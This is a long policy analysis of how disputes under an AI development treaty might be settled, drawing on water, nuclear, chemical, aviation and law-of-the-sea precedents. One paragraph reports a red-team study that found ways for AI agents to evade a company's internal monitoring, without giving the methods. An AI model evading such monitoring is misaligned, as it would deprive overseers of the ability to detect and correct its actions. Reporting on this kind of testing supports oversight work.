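The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 divides six rivers between India and Pakistan. Questions go first to a commission with one member from each country. Technical "differences" then go to a neutral expert, and "disputes" to a court of arbitration (World Bank fact sheet, 2018). The arrangement worked reasonably well for the Baglihar dam, where the expert decided the case in 2007 after about a year and a half.

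It worked badly for two other Indian hydroelectric plants, Kishenganga and Ratle, whose designs Pakistan considers illegal. In 2016 Pakistan asked for a court and India asked for a neutral expert, and the treaty did not let the World Bank decide which request took priority. The Bank paused both procedures in December 2016 to give the two governments time to agree. It ended the pause in March 2022 without an agreement, and that October, six years after the requests, it appointed both an expert and a court chairman.

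The expert, Michel Lino, visited both plants in June 2024. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India declared the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" and then asked him to suspend the case, which India itself had started. He refused, reasoning that agreeing would let one party decide alone when the proceedings stopped and resumed. India withdrew, and in November 2025 he held a five-day meeting in Vienna that only Pakistan's team attended. He kept sending India the papers and told it that it could return at any time. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, the registry for the case, describes these events in *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026).

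After India withdrew, Lino still had the authority to decide, but he had less evidence. He gave up on further site visits, and India stopped sending construction schedules. He had never had the power to stop construction. Pakistan had asked him to obtain a commitment from India not to pour concrete for Ratle's spillway until after a second visit. He found that the treaty did not allow him to demand this, but he warned India that it might have to alter finished structures later.

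Lino's decision is now due in July 2027, and India's last schedule had the spillway and intakes finished in the second half of that year. In August 2026 a separate court of arbitration restricted the concrete work until 90 days after Lino decides, but India rejects that court's authority (Daily Sabah's *Int'l panel rules India to comply with water-sharing with Pakistan*). In October India's terms were unchanged (Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026)).

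Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid some of this by fixing in advance which procedure comes first and stating that the expert continues if one side stops participating. The power to order a pause matters more for AI than for dams, because engineers can rebuild a spillway, whereas the owner of a finished model can copy it to another country in an afternoon.

The If Anyone Builds It draft already gives its agency part of that power. The agency may pause a declared training run if monitoring reveals worrying abilities, and a party must switch off any chips that the agency cannot monitor well enough. Neither rule helps when the host insists that a suspected site is a warehouse.

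### The board that seems never to have met

The 2015 Iran deal provided for a faster opinion that carried less weight. A government that accused another of breaking the deal took its complaint to the joint commission, which had 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers then had another 15 days. Instead of the ministers, or alongside them, a party could turn to an advisory board with one member from each side and an independent third, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism that Could Lead to the Snap Back*. The board had 15 days to give a non-binding opinion. Negotiators expected it to look into technical matters, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The commission then had five days to consider the opinion. The procedure could take up to 35 days before the complaint reached the UN Security Council, according to Security Council Report (2025),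 an organisation that follows the council's work.

A board with two partisan members has an advantage in a technical dispute because each can explain its own side's equipment to the independent third member, and few people will doubt a fact that both accept. When the two disagree, the independent member decides. The deal had no procedure for choosing that member if the two sides could not agree, so an accused state could have stalled the board's formation by withholding agreement.

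The board seems never to have met, so nobody found out how it would have performed. France, Germany and Britain invoked the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020, but a chart by Iran Watch records that the deadline for discussion was extended indefinitely three weeks later. When the three governments took the case to the Security Council in August 2025, China objected that the joint commission had never decided to start the procedure and could not work properly after the United States left the deal. *JCPOA at a Deadlock* (2025), published by the Russian research institute PIR Center, supports China's position. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), the three European governments insisted that they had triggered the procedure in 2020 and that the deal's coordinator had publicly acknowledged this the same day.

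After five years, the governments could not agree on whether the procedure had begun, let alone on its result. In an AI treaty, the complainant's written notice should be enough to start the procedure. The deadlines would also have to be shorter, since a thousand H100s could finish a forbidden training run in less than 35 days.

### An investigation without a Security Council vote

The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons whenever a member state reports it. The General Assembly gave this mandate in 1987, in resolution 42/37 C, and the Security Council endorsed such investigations the next year. Because the mandate is standing, an investigation does not need a Council vote, so no permanent member can veto it.

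The best-known use was in Syria in 2013. The Syrian government asked for an investigation in March, after an attack near Aleppo, but then argued with the UN for months about which other sites the team could visit. The experts reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days later, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a suburb a few miles from their hotel. The experts entered Ghouta on 26 August, took samples and interviewed survivors, and on 16 September reported clear and convincing evidence of sarin.

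The experts' mandate did not cover who had fired the rockets, a question later assigned to an investigative body created by vote. But their published report included the compass bearings along which some of the rockets had arrived, which let outsiders look into the question. Human Rights Watch drew the bearings on a map and found that the lines crossed at a Syrian army base, although other analysts disputed that the rockets could fly that far.

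The General Assembly could give the Secretary-General a similar mandate for AI. The United States and China could not veto it there, but they could still keep the experts out. Being kept out would hurt an AI investigation more than a chemical one. A chemical attack leaves victims and contaminated soil, some of which may be outside the attacker's control, while a forbidden training run leaves little evidence outside the data center. The experts could study satellite images and chip sales and interview people who had left the country. This might show that a state had bought chips it could not account for, but probably not what it had done with them.

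### Who could be neutral about AI

A water engineer from a third country can judge an Indian dam, but it is harder to find someone from a third country who knows how a frontier AI model is trained. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and repeat a common belief that only a few hundred people are critical. Part of their evidence is the 2,708 names credited on six leading models, three from American companies and three from Chinese ones. About a fifth of the names are on the Chinese models. Many of these people hold shares in a company that a finding could damage.

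The shortage of neutral experts is easy to exaggerate because it depends on the question in dispute. An electrical engineer from Brazil can count servers or check a power meter. A good computer scientist in Zurich or Singapore can repeat a declared computation and check whether the result matches. Recent experience inside a frontier laboratory is needed mainly when the parties disagree about what a piece of code was for, such as whether it was an improved training method or an ordinary test. Many more possible experts are therefore available for a treaty that limits only chips and FLOP than for one that also restricts research.

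The UN's scientific panel on AI would need different powers to act as a neutral investigator of one country's data centre, because its mandate is to assess the field. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres said in September 2025 that the panel would have 40 members and would provide "independent insights" into the technology's opportunities and risks. Investigating disputes would also put the panel's scientific reputation at risk in every case. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that same week that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", and it would probably see an investigating panel as such an effort.

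National institutes have more practical skill. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested advanced models for dangerous abilities. But they belong to governments, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept a British official as neutral in a dispute with Washington. The network that several governments' institutes formed in 2024 did not include China. Institute staff would be better suited to the two partisan seats on an Iran-style board, which do not require neutrality.

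In late 2026 two American companies gave private evaluators unusually deep access. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

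Such access can reveal things that no satellite would. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published in October, describes three weeks that two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, training runs in which a model learns from rewards. Outsiders could not have learned about these gaps without OpenAI's help. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs of its most capable models.

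These arrangements would not suit a treaty unchanged, because the party being evaluated makes most of the choices. The company picks the evaluator, agrees on the scope and decides what to redact. That is tolerable when the company wants to find its own mistakes, but a state suspected of cheating could use the same controls to hide violations, for example by redacting the number of chips as a trade secret. Someone other than the inspected state should rule on redactions, and the finding on whether the state complied should be exempt from them. A request for a delay should also expire within days.

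Nationality is the other obstacle. METR is American, as are both companies. It seems unlikely that Chinese examiners would be allowed to work in Anthropic's offices, or METR's staff in a Chinese military laboratory. The two powers could instead agree on a list of experts from other countries when they sign the treaty, and let the technical secretariat draw names by lot for each case. If the list has N names and each power may strike out s of them in advance, at least N − 2s remain. With 60 names and 20 strikes each, that leaves at least 20 experts whom both sides have accepted, and neither side can reject one after a dispute starts. Experts on the list would have to give up shares in AI companies, which would shorten the list, perhaps severely.

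### Six days in the MIRI drafts

Neither MIRI draft provides for a neutral expert. A party that suspects another of a violation sends it a notice, with copies to the director-general and the executive council. The accused must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not satisfy the accuser, the council can ask the technical staff for more documents, hold closed technical sessions or consider a challenge inspection. The council also determines whether there was a violation. In Scher and colleagues' draft the council has only two members, so the United States and China would be the only judges of an American accusation against China.

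The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, which the drafters halved to five because digital developments spread so quickly. In their notes on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they acknowledge that even five "may need to be adjusted downward".

It does look too long for a big cluster. Suppose the accused uses all five days, the council calls for an inspection the moment they are over, and the host then opens the site at the end of the 24 hours it is allowed. That makes six days, or 518,400 seconds. In that time, 100,000 H100s at 40% of full speed would perform

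100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 518,400 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is twenty times the drafts' cap of 10^24. The cluster would pass the cap in about seven hours, and the accused would still have more than a day left just to acknowledge the notice.

A cluster that large is hard to hide, so the dispute would more likely concern what the chips at a known site were doing. The obvious remedy is a standstill, under which the host stops the disputed work as soon as it receives the notice and resumes once it has given a satisfactory answer. Outsiders could partly check that the work had stopped from the site's heat and power use. A standstill would also give the host a reason to answer in hours instead of days.

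Rivals could abuse a standstill to slow each other down. If an H100 chip costs roughly $31,000, its 2025 price, and lasts four years, leaving 100,000 of them idle wastes about $2 million of hardware a day, not counting lost business. A yearly limit on notices, or a rule that the accuser pays if the suspicion proves baseless, would keep the cost down.

The six days are less alarming for a hidden site with a thousand chips, which would complete only a fifth of a forbidden run in that time. The greater danger there is that the council has no deadline. If the run started on the day of the notice and the council deliberated for 23 days, the run would have time to finish before the host had to open the site.

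The notice also tells the host which building has attracted attention. This does little harm at a declared data centre, where cameras and seals would show whether chips had left, but at an undeclared one it gives the host five days to empty the rooms. The drafts do not require a party to wait for an answer before requesting a challenge inspection, so a government with good evidence of a hidden site would do better to request the inspection first and the explanation afterwards.

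## Courts and arbitration

A neutral expert can count the chips in sixty-three rooms joined by a cable, but whether the treaty treats those rooms as one large cluster or sixty-three small ones is a legal question. States can take it to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, a standing court of fifteen judges that hears disputes between states, or to an arbitral tribunal, a panel set up for a single case. A tribunal usually has three or five members, some of whom the parties choose. The ICJ and a tribunal can both give binding rulings, but only if the accused state has at some point agreed to let them.

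### How states give consent and limit it

Two governments can agree to take a dispute to the ICJ after it has begun, though one that expects to lose has little reason to agree. A state can also accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance by making a declaration that covers most of its legal disputes with other states that have made one. A little over seventy states have done this, but the United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. France withdrew its declaration in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific, and the United States withdrew its own in 1985, while Nicaragua was suing it. The People's Republic of China disowned the declaration that the Nationalist government had made in 1946, and neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has made one.

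Even Britain's acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction has conditions. Another government must give Britain six months' written notice before suing, according to the declaration in ICJ's *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*. Britain also excludes disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear-weapon states under the NPT take part in the case. Some states can add exclusions with immediate effect. Canada reserves this right, according to the Dutch government's treaty database at Overheid.nl. In 1984, the United States tried to exclude disputes with Central American states immediately, three days before Nicaragua filed its case, but the Court held it to the six months' notice promised in its declaration.

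An AI treaty would therefore need a dispute clause of its own, by which each party consents when it joins. Existing clauses vary a good deal:

| Treaty | Where a dispute goes if talks fail | Can one side start the case alone? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention on civil aviation | The aviation organisation's council, then the ICJ or a tribunal | Yes | An appeal suspends most decisions |
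| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | By default, a five-member tribunal | Yes | States may exclude military activities and sea boundaries |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements | Usually a three-member tribunal | Yes | The clause does not cover suspected diversion of nuclear material |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The ICJ | No | The accused can decline |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Any peaceful means the parties choose | No | The accused can decline, and defence is outside the treaty |

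The AI convention comes from the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it in 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*. Under Article 29 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), parties in a dispute must seek a settlement "through negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice", which may include the conference of the parties. The article names no court and sets no deadline, so a government can keep a case away from judges by rejecting every method its opponent suggests.

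Article 29 would not apply to many AI disputes, because the convention excludes national defence, lets parties exempt work that protects their national security, and mostly does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use. A secret training run would probably fall under at least one of those exceptions. But the convention forbids all reservations except one for federal states, so governments cannot add further exceptions when they join. A treaty on AI development should include the same rule.

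The wording of a security exception determines who judges whether it applies. A 1956 treaty between the United States and Nicaragua allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. The ICJ held that it could decide for itself what was necessary, and that the American measures were not. It contrasted the treaty's wording with that of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which protects action that a state "considers necessary". The trade agreement's wording leaves much more of the decision to the accused state. Washington and Beijing would probably both want similar wording in an AI treaty, where it could cover almost any large data centre. A narrower exception could let a host state hide what its chips are computing but still require it to let inspectors count the chips.

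Nuclear safeguards agreements have had arbitration clauses for decades, but nobody has used one, according to Fisher and Mayhew's *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements*. The inspected state and the IAEA would each name an arbitrator, and those two would choose a third. When governments negotiated the model agreement, they excluded suspected diversion of nuclear material from the clause so that arbitration would not weaken the power of the IAEA's Board of Governors to judge it. The Board has since reported six states to the Security Council for non-compliance, and arbitration was not available in any of those cases. Fisher and Mayhew think arbitration might help when a state obstructs inspectors for a long time, but they warn that losing a case would damage the IAEA's credibility.

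### Rulings against the United States and China

In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining its harbours and backing the contras, rebels who were fighting its government. The Court ordered the United States to stop interfering with the ports and, that November, ruled that it had jurisdiction. In January 1985 the United States announced that it would take no further part, and the judges heard Nicaragua's witnesses without it. On 27 June 1986, in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, they ruled that the United States had used force unlawfully and intervened in Nicaragua's affairs, and that it had to stop and pay compensation.

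An American reservation kept the Court from applying the UN Charter and other multilateral treaties in this case, so the judges relied mostly on customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Customary law forbids attacks on a neighbour, but it does not limit the computation (FLOP) used for AI. A similar reservation to an AI treaty could therefore leave the judges with no rule to apply.

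The United States did not comply with the International Court of Justice's June 1986 judgment. In October 1986 President Reagan signed a law authorising more aid to the contras. The United States vetoed two Security Council resolutions on the judgment that year, the second of which called for full and immediate compliance, according to Security Council Report's *S/18428*. According to a UN Security Council record, its delegate argued that nothing in the Charter could create consent to jurisdiction where none existed. The General Assembly then voted 94 to 3, with 47 abstentions, to call for compliance (*Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 27 June 1986*, 1986).

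Nicaragua filed its compensation claim in 1988. In 1990 its voters elected a government friendlier to the United States, and that government dropped the case in September 1991. The United States gave it economic aid but never paid compensation under the judgment. Congress had refused further military aid to the contras in 1988, though the Iran–Contra scandal and regional peace talks probably influenced that decision more than the Court did.

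In January 2013 the Philippines began arbitration against China over the South China Sea under the Law of the Sea convention. China has never accepted the case. It refused to appoint an arbitrator, so the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea appointed the remaining arbitrators. In 2006 China had excluded disputes about military activities and sea boundaries, as the convention permits. The Philippines therefore asked narrower questions, such as whether the convention allowed China's claim to historic rights inside a dashed line around most of the sea. On 12 July 2016 the tribunal ruled that the convention did not allow this claim and that China had violated Philippine rights.

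China's exclusions still had some effect. The tribunal declined to rule on a stand-off between Chinese ships and Philippine marines at Second Thomas Shoal, which it considered a military activity. But it did rule on China's island-building at Mischief Reef, because China had repeatedly described the work as civilian. A government that declares a data centre commercial, perhaps to avoid suspicion, could similarly find it hard to claim a military exemption later.

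China called the award null and void and did not comply with it, keeping its artificial islands. It did let Filipino fishermen return to the waters around Scarborough Shoal in late 2016, when relations with Manila improved, and in July 2024 the two governments made a temporary arrangement for supplying the Philippine troops at Second Thomas Shoal. But Chinese coast guard ships have also turned water cannon on Philippine vessels, and in September 2025 China announced a nature reserve at Scarborough. The award still influenced other governments. The Philippines, which had not asked for money, gained a legal position that others could support, and the United States adopted the main findings as its own policy in 2020.

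### Two cases against Russia

The Netherlands achieved more in a smaller case. In September 2013 Russian officers seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship, after a protest at an oil platform, and detained the thirty people on board. The Netherlands started arbitration, but Russia refused to take part, arguing that it had excluded disputes over law enforcement when it joined the Law of the Sea convention. The arbitrators held that the convention allowed such an exclusion only for fisheries and marine research.

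Before the arbitrators met, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had ordered Russia to release the ship and the people in return for a bond of €3.6 million. Russia did not accept the order, but it let the people go under a domestic amnesty that December and returned the ship in 2014. The arbitrators ruled against Russia in 2015 and in 2017 set compensation at about €5.4 million. In 2019 Russia agreed to pay €2.7 million, about half that amount, as a final settlement. Russia could be flexible because the ship had no military value and the sum was trivial, and it might have been less flexible about a data centre.

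A missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. In March 2022, Australia and the Netherlands took Russia to the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, in a case that is still open. The council has 36 member states, and none may vote on a dispute to which it is a party. Russia walked out in June 2024, calling the proceedings a "farce" and refusing in advance to recognise any decision, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia leaves debate between Australia and Netherlands in case about MH17 downing* (2024).

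On 12 May 2025 the council found Russia responsible, and on 30 June it ordered the three governments to negotiate reparations. Australia and the Netherlands asked for talks in August. Russia never replied and appealed to the ICJ on 18 September, according to EEAS's *Ukraine*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service. Russia had never brought a case there before. It argues that the council has no jurisdiction because a clause of the Chicago Convention preserves states' freedom of action in war. Pezzano (2026) responds in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* that an aggressor cannot benefit from such a clause. He concedes that this rule would be hard to apply here, because no authoritative body has found that Russia was already committing aggression in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

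Russia has paid nothing under the ICAO council's decision on MH17. It filed its written case on 29 June 2026, according to TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*. The Netherlands and Australia will reply next, and a Russian official expects the hearings that follow to be lengthy, according to РИА Новости's *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026). On 5 November the Russian Foreign Ministry said the council's decision was frozen and the case had reached the merits, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026).

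ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* reproduces the convention's rule that an appeal suspends most council decisions until the Court decides the appeal. A state in default is supposed to lose its votes in the organisation, but an appeal postpones that too. Decisions about whether an airline is following the convention, however, stay in force during an appeal unless the council decides otherwise. An AI treaty should use the airline rule for any order to switch off chips, because otherwise the accused could keep training during an appeal.

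In its appeal, Russia is now arguing about evidence before a court whose ruling is final and binding under the Chicago Convention. The appeal takes little effort and delays the outcome, but if Russia loses, it will find it harder to complain that only a political body has judged it.

### Which AI disputes suit a court

Courts are too slow to stop a training run. A hidden site with a thousand H100s could finish a forbidden run in 29 days, while the four cases took between 22 and 42 months from filing to a ruling on the merits. In 22 months, the site could finish 23 such runs, one after another. Interim orders come sooner, but the one in the Nicaragua case took 31 days and the one for the *Arctic Sunrise* took 32 from the Dutch request, both longer than a single run.

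Judges can act quickly in urgent cases. In 1999 Germany asked the International Court of Justice to stop the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, in Arizona. The Court issued its order the next day, but Arizona executed him anyway. A treaty could keep arbitrators on call to order a halt within hours, but someone would still have to enforce the order against the host state.

The judges would also need evidence from inside the host's buildings. In a 1949 case about mines in Albanian waters that had damaged British warships, the ICJ held that a state without access to another's territory may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. An AI treaty could go further and let a tribunal count a refusal to admit inspectors against the host. The refusal would not prove a forbidden run, but the host would have more to lose by refusing.

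Judges are well suited to questions about what the treaty means. They might have to decide whether chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as China's, or whether three training runs on the same model count as one. An answer would settle many later cases, and neither side would have to admit to cheating. If the accused state refused to take part, the treaty body might still ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which is not binding and does not require that state's consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its executive council do this with the UN General Assembly's permission. If an answer takes three years, everyone may have already abandoned the training method in question, so the treaty should set a limit of perhaps sixty days.

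Compensation claims can wait longer. If a false accusation leaves a large cluster idle, a tribunal can decide how much is owed a year later without much harm. It could also wait to decide a host's claim that inspectors damaged its equipment.

Misuse of inspection rights may be the best subject for a court, because the United States and China would often be the ones complaining. Either might accuse the other of copying a model during an inspection, or of requesting inspections mainly to slow down a competitor. A tribunal could not undo the theft of a secret, but it could award damages, bar particular inspectors and limit further requests from a state that had abused them. These remedies give both countries a reason to accept a court's jurisdiction, though they would give up some of their own freedom to refuse inspections.

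The parties would have to consent to jurisdiction in a form that is hard to take back. The clause should let an outside official fill empty seats on a tribunal and let the case continue if one side stops taking part. It should also cover acts committed before a party withdraws from the treaty. Nicaragua's case against the United States survived the American withdrawal of consent because Nicaragua had filed first, but under an AI treaty the accuser might not discover a violation until after the violator had withdrawn.

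## Referral to the Security Council and what a veto blocks

The UN Security Council can order countries to stop selling chips to a state that breaks an AI treaty. A court can rule that China or the United States has broken the treaty, but it cannot give other countries that order. The Council's decisions bind every UN member under Article 25 of the UN Charter, including states that never joined the treaty. Many arms treaties refer serious violations to the Council for this reason, even though any of its five permanent members can veto a response.

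### How a case reaches the Council

The IAEA has used referral more than any other treaty body. Its inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds a breach, the IAEA Statute requires it to call on the state to remedy it and to report the case to all member states, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Statute sets no deadline and, as Fisher and Mayhew point out, does not define non-compliance, so the Board has wide discretion over when to act.

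The Board can take these last steps together or one at a time, according to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*. It found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 but did not report the breach to the Council until 9 September 2026 (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). A hidden site with a thousand chips could have finished fifteen forbidden training runs between those two votes. An AI treaty could avoid this delay by making the finding and the referral a single decision.

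Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the executive council can bring a case of particular gravity and urgency straight to the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the executive council's members cannot agree, a referral needs the votes of two thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes. The conference of all the parties can also refer a grave case.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors and no executive council. A party that believes another has broken the convention may complain directly to the Security Council, and should include all the evidence it has. Every party promises to cooperate with any investigation the Council then starts. This process is quick, but no independent body tests the evidence before it reaches the Council.

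No permanent member can veto a referral under any of these treaties. Russia and China voted against reporting Iran in September 2026, but the Board reported it by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions.

### What the Council may order

Chapter VI of the UN Charter lets the Security Council investigate a dispute and recommend ways to settle it peacefully. Chapter VII lets the Council give orders once it determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then demand a temporary halt to an activity, impose sanctions or authorise force. In an AI case, it could order a host to switch off a cluster and forbid all UN members to supply it with chips. Governments would still have to carry out the ban through their own laws and customs officers, as Wasil and colleagues note of sanctions generally in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024).

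The Security Council decides whether a forbidden training run counts as a threat to the peace. Its members set a useful precedent in January 1992, when they declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was such a threat and promised "appropriate measures" whenever the IAEA reported a violation. A similar declaration when an AI treaty took effect would settle the question before anyone was accused of a violation, though it would not oblige the Council to act.

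So far the Council's work on AI has mostly been discussion. It held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency, and met on it again in December 2024 and September 2025. On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement promising to keep following what AI means for the Council's work. According to the Stimson Center, an American research institute, the statement avoided taking a position on how to govern AI. France was the only permanent member to support it.

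*The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) finds that the Council has no regular source of technical advice on AI risks and has done little to work out when AI might amount to a threat to the peace. The most recent discussion it covers, an informal dialogue on 2 September 2026, was about practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. A new Council body for AI would need agreement among the permanent members, which does not exist. The Center expects the permanent members that are developing military AI to resist regulation of it, and suggests that the Council start by using AI in its own peace operations. This is sensible advice, but the Council would still have nobody who could evaluate a technical report under an AI treaty.

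### How the Council counts votes

Article 27 of the Charter gives each of the Council's fifteen members one vote. Procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting, need nine votes in favour, and no state can veto them. Every other decision needs nine votes in favour, with no permanent member voting against. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but the Council has long let a resolution pass when one of them abstains, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971.

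Seven members without a veto can also defeat a resolution by voting no or abstaining, because it needs nine of the Council's 15 votes to pass.

The procedural rule means a major power cannot keep itself or its friends off the agenda. In March 2026 the Council voted 11 to 2 to hold a meeting on Iran's nuclear programme despite objections from Russia and China, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* (2026). The Iranian newspaper Kayhan reported the same result on 27 October, when the Council met to discuss the IAEA's referral. In 1945 the great powers also claimed the right to veto decisions on whether a matter was procedural, but no one has successfully used this "double veto" for decades.

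Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on decisions under Chapter VI or on encouraging a settlement through a regional organisation. The party may still vote, and use its veto if it has one, on sanctions or force under Chapter VII.

The great powers settled on this division at Yalta in February 1945. The United States and Britain had wanted parties to a dispute to abstain, while the Soviet Union insisted that the permanent members should always be able to vote. Stalin accepted Franklin Roosevelt's compromise, which let the Council look into a great power's disputes without that power's consent but did not let it coerce that power.

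Members followed the abstention rule in some early cases. In February 1946, Britain and France did not vote on a resolution about their troops in Syria and Lebanon. The last clear example came in 1960, when Argentina, then an elected member, did not vote on its complaint that Israel had abducted Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires. Since then, members have usually avoided the question of who must abstain by not specifying which chapter a resolution falls under, or by calling the matter a "situation" instead of a dispute. Norway argued that Russia should have abstained from the February 2022 vote on its invasion of Ukraine, but Russia's veto stood.

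The rule that parties to a dispute must abstain from Chapter VI votes would do little for an AI treaty, even if it were strictly observed. If the United States accused China and asked for an investigation under Chapter VI, both would have to abstain. Nine of the other thirteen members would have to vote in favour, so any five could block the investigation by withholding their support. Russia, which would not be a party to the dispute, could still veto it.

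### What survives a veto

A veto stops only what requires the Council's approval, and much of a treaty's response to a violation does not:

| Possible response | Can a veto in the Council stop it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions that bind all UN members | Yes | Russia and China protected Syria in 2017 |
| Authorisation of force | Yes | None against a permanent member |
| A Council investigation or expert panel | Yes | Russia and China ended the Iran panel in 2026 |
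| A Council demand to comply | Yes | The United States over Nicaragua in 1986 |
| A Council meeting | No | Iran in October 2026 |
| A treaty body's finding, and its publication | No | The IAEA's finding against Iran in 2025 |
| Loss of rights under the treaty | No | Syria lost its vote in the OPCW in 2021 |
| Sanctions by individual states | No | Western sanctions on Russia since 2022 |
| Withdrawal by other parties | No | The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 |

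A veto harms fact-finding most when it blocks a Council investigation. In October 2017, eleven members voted to extend the mandate of a panel identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria, but Russia vetoed the extension, according to UN News' *Security Council fails to extend mandate of panel* (2017). A treaty body that employs its own inspectors avoids this problem because their mandate comes from the treaty and does not expire when the Council disagrees.

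The treaty's own rules could still block responses that a Security Council veto cannot stop. If the two-member council in Scher and colleagues' revised draft decided by consensus whether a party had broken the agreement, as it does with challenge inspections, an accused member could block the finding before the matter reached the Security Council.

Losing treaty rights can be a penalty if the rights are worth having. In June 1994 the IAEA's Board suspended most technical aid to North Korea, which left the agency three days later. An AI treaty could let its members share safety research, buy chips more freely or request inspections of each other, and suspend those rights for a violator. Losing most of these rights would hurt the United States or China less than it would hurt a smaller country. The exception is the right to inspect each other, which neither could suspend for the other without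 risking its own access.

Binding sanctions matter less when a few countries control the supply of the restricted goods. A worldwide ban on selling rifles needs dozens of governments to cooperate, but a ban on selling the machines that print the most advanced chips mainly needs the Netherlands. A veto would therefore do less damage to an AI treaty than to an arms embargo, as long as the violator still depended on foreign suppliers, which China is working to avoid.

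### The nuclear cases

The IAEA has referred six states, one of them twice, and none was a permanent member. In three cases, the Council did not have to decide whether to put pressure on a reluctant government. It was already disarming Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The Board reported Romania in 1992 and Libya in 2004 for information only, since Romania's new government had itself asked for an inspection and Libya was giving up its weapons programme. The other four referrals are more informative:

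| Referral | Russian and Chinese votes on the Board | What the Council did next |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | Russia for, China against | Called on it to comply, without sanctions |
| Iran, 2006 | Both for | Imposed sanctions after ten months |
| Syria, 2011 | Both against | Took no action |
| Iran, 2026 | Both against | Held a meeting on 27 October |

The pattern is clear enough, though there are only four cases. The Council imposed sanctions when Russia and China had already supported the referral. When they opposed it, their votes on the Board were a good guide to what the Council would do. The Council had promised appropriate measures only a year before the North Korean referral, but it did not impose sanctions until the country tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

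The Council's earlier action against Iran had some effect, but slowly. It adopted a series of sanctions resolutions between 2006 and 2010, and Iran gained relief from them in the 2015 deal. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Council action unlikely in 2026 because Russia and China have condemned the referral as lacking a legal basis.

The Syrian case may be the most worrying for an AI treaty. Syria had no veto, but an ally with one protected it. A country with close ties to the United States or China could expect similar protection if the Council had to deal with a hidden data centre there. There is less precedent for an accusation against the United States or China themselves, because the NPT does not require either to accept IAEA safeguards and the Board has never considered such a case.

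### Russia's complaint against the United States

In 2022, Russia filed a complaint with the Council under the Biological Weapons Convention, alleging that the United States, a permanent member, was running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine said the laboratories did public health work with American support. At Russia's request, the convention's parties discussed the allegations at a formal consultative meeting in Geneva in August and September, but they reached no agreed conclusion.

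On 24 October Russia complained to the Security Council, the first time a state had used that clause. It proposed a commission of all fifteen Council members to investigate and report by the end of November. A UN disarmament official told the Council that the UN knew of no such weapons programme and had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate one.

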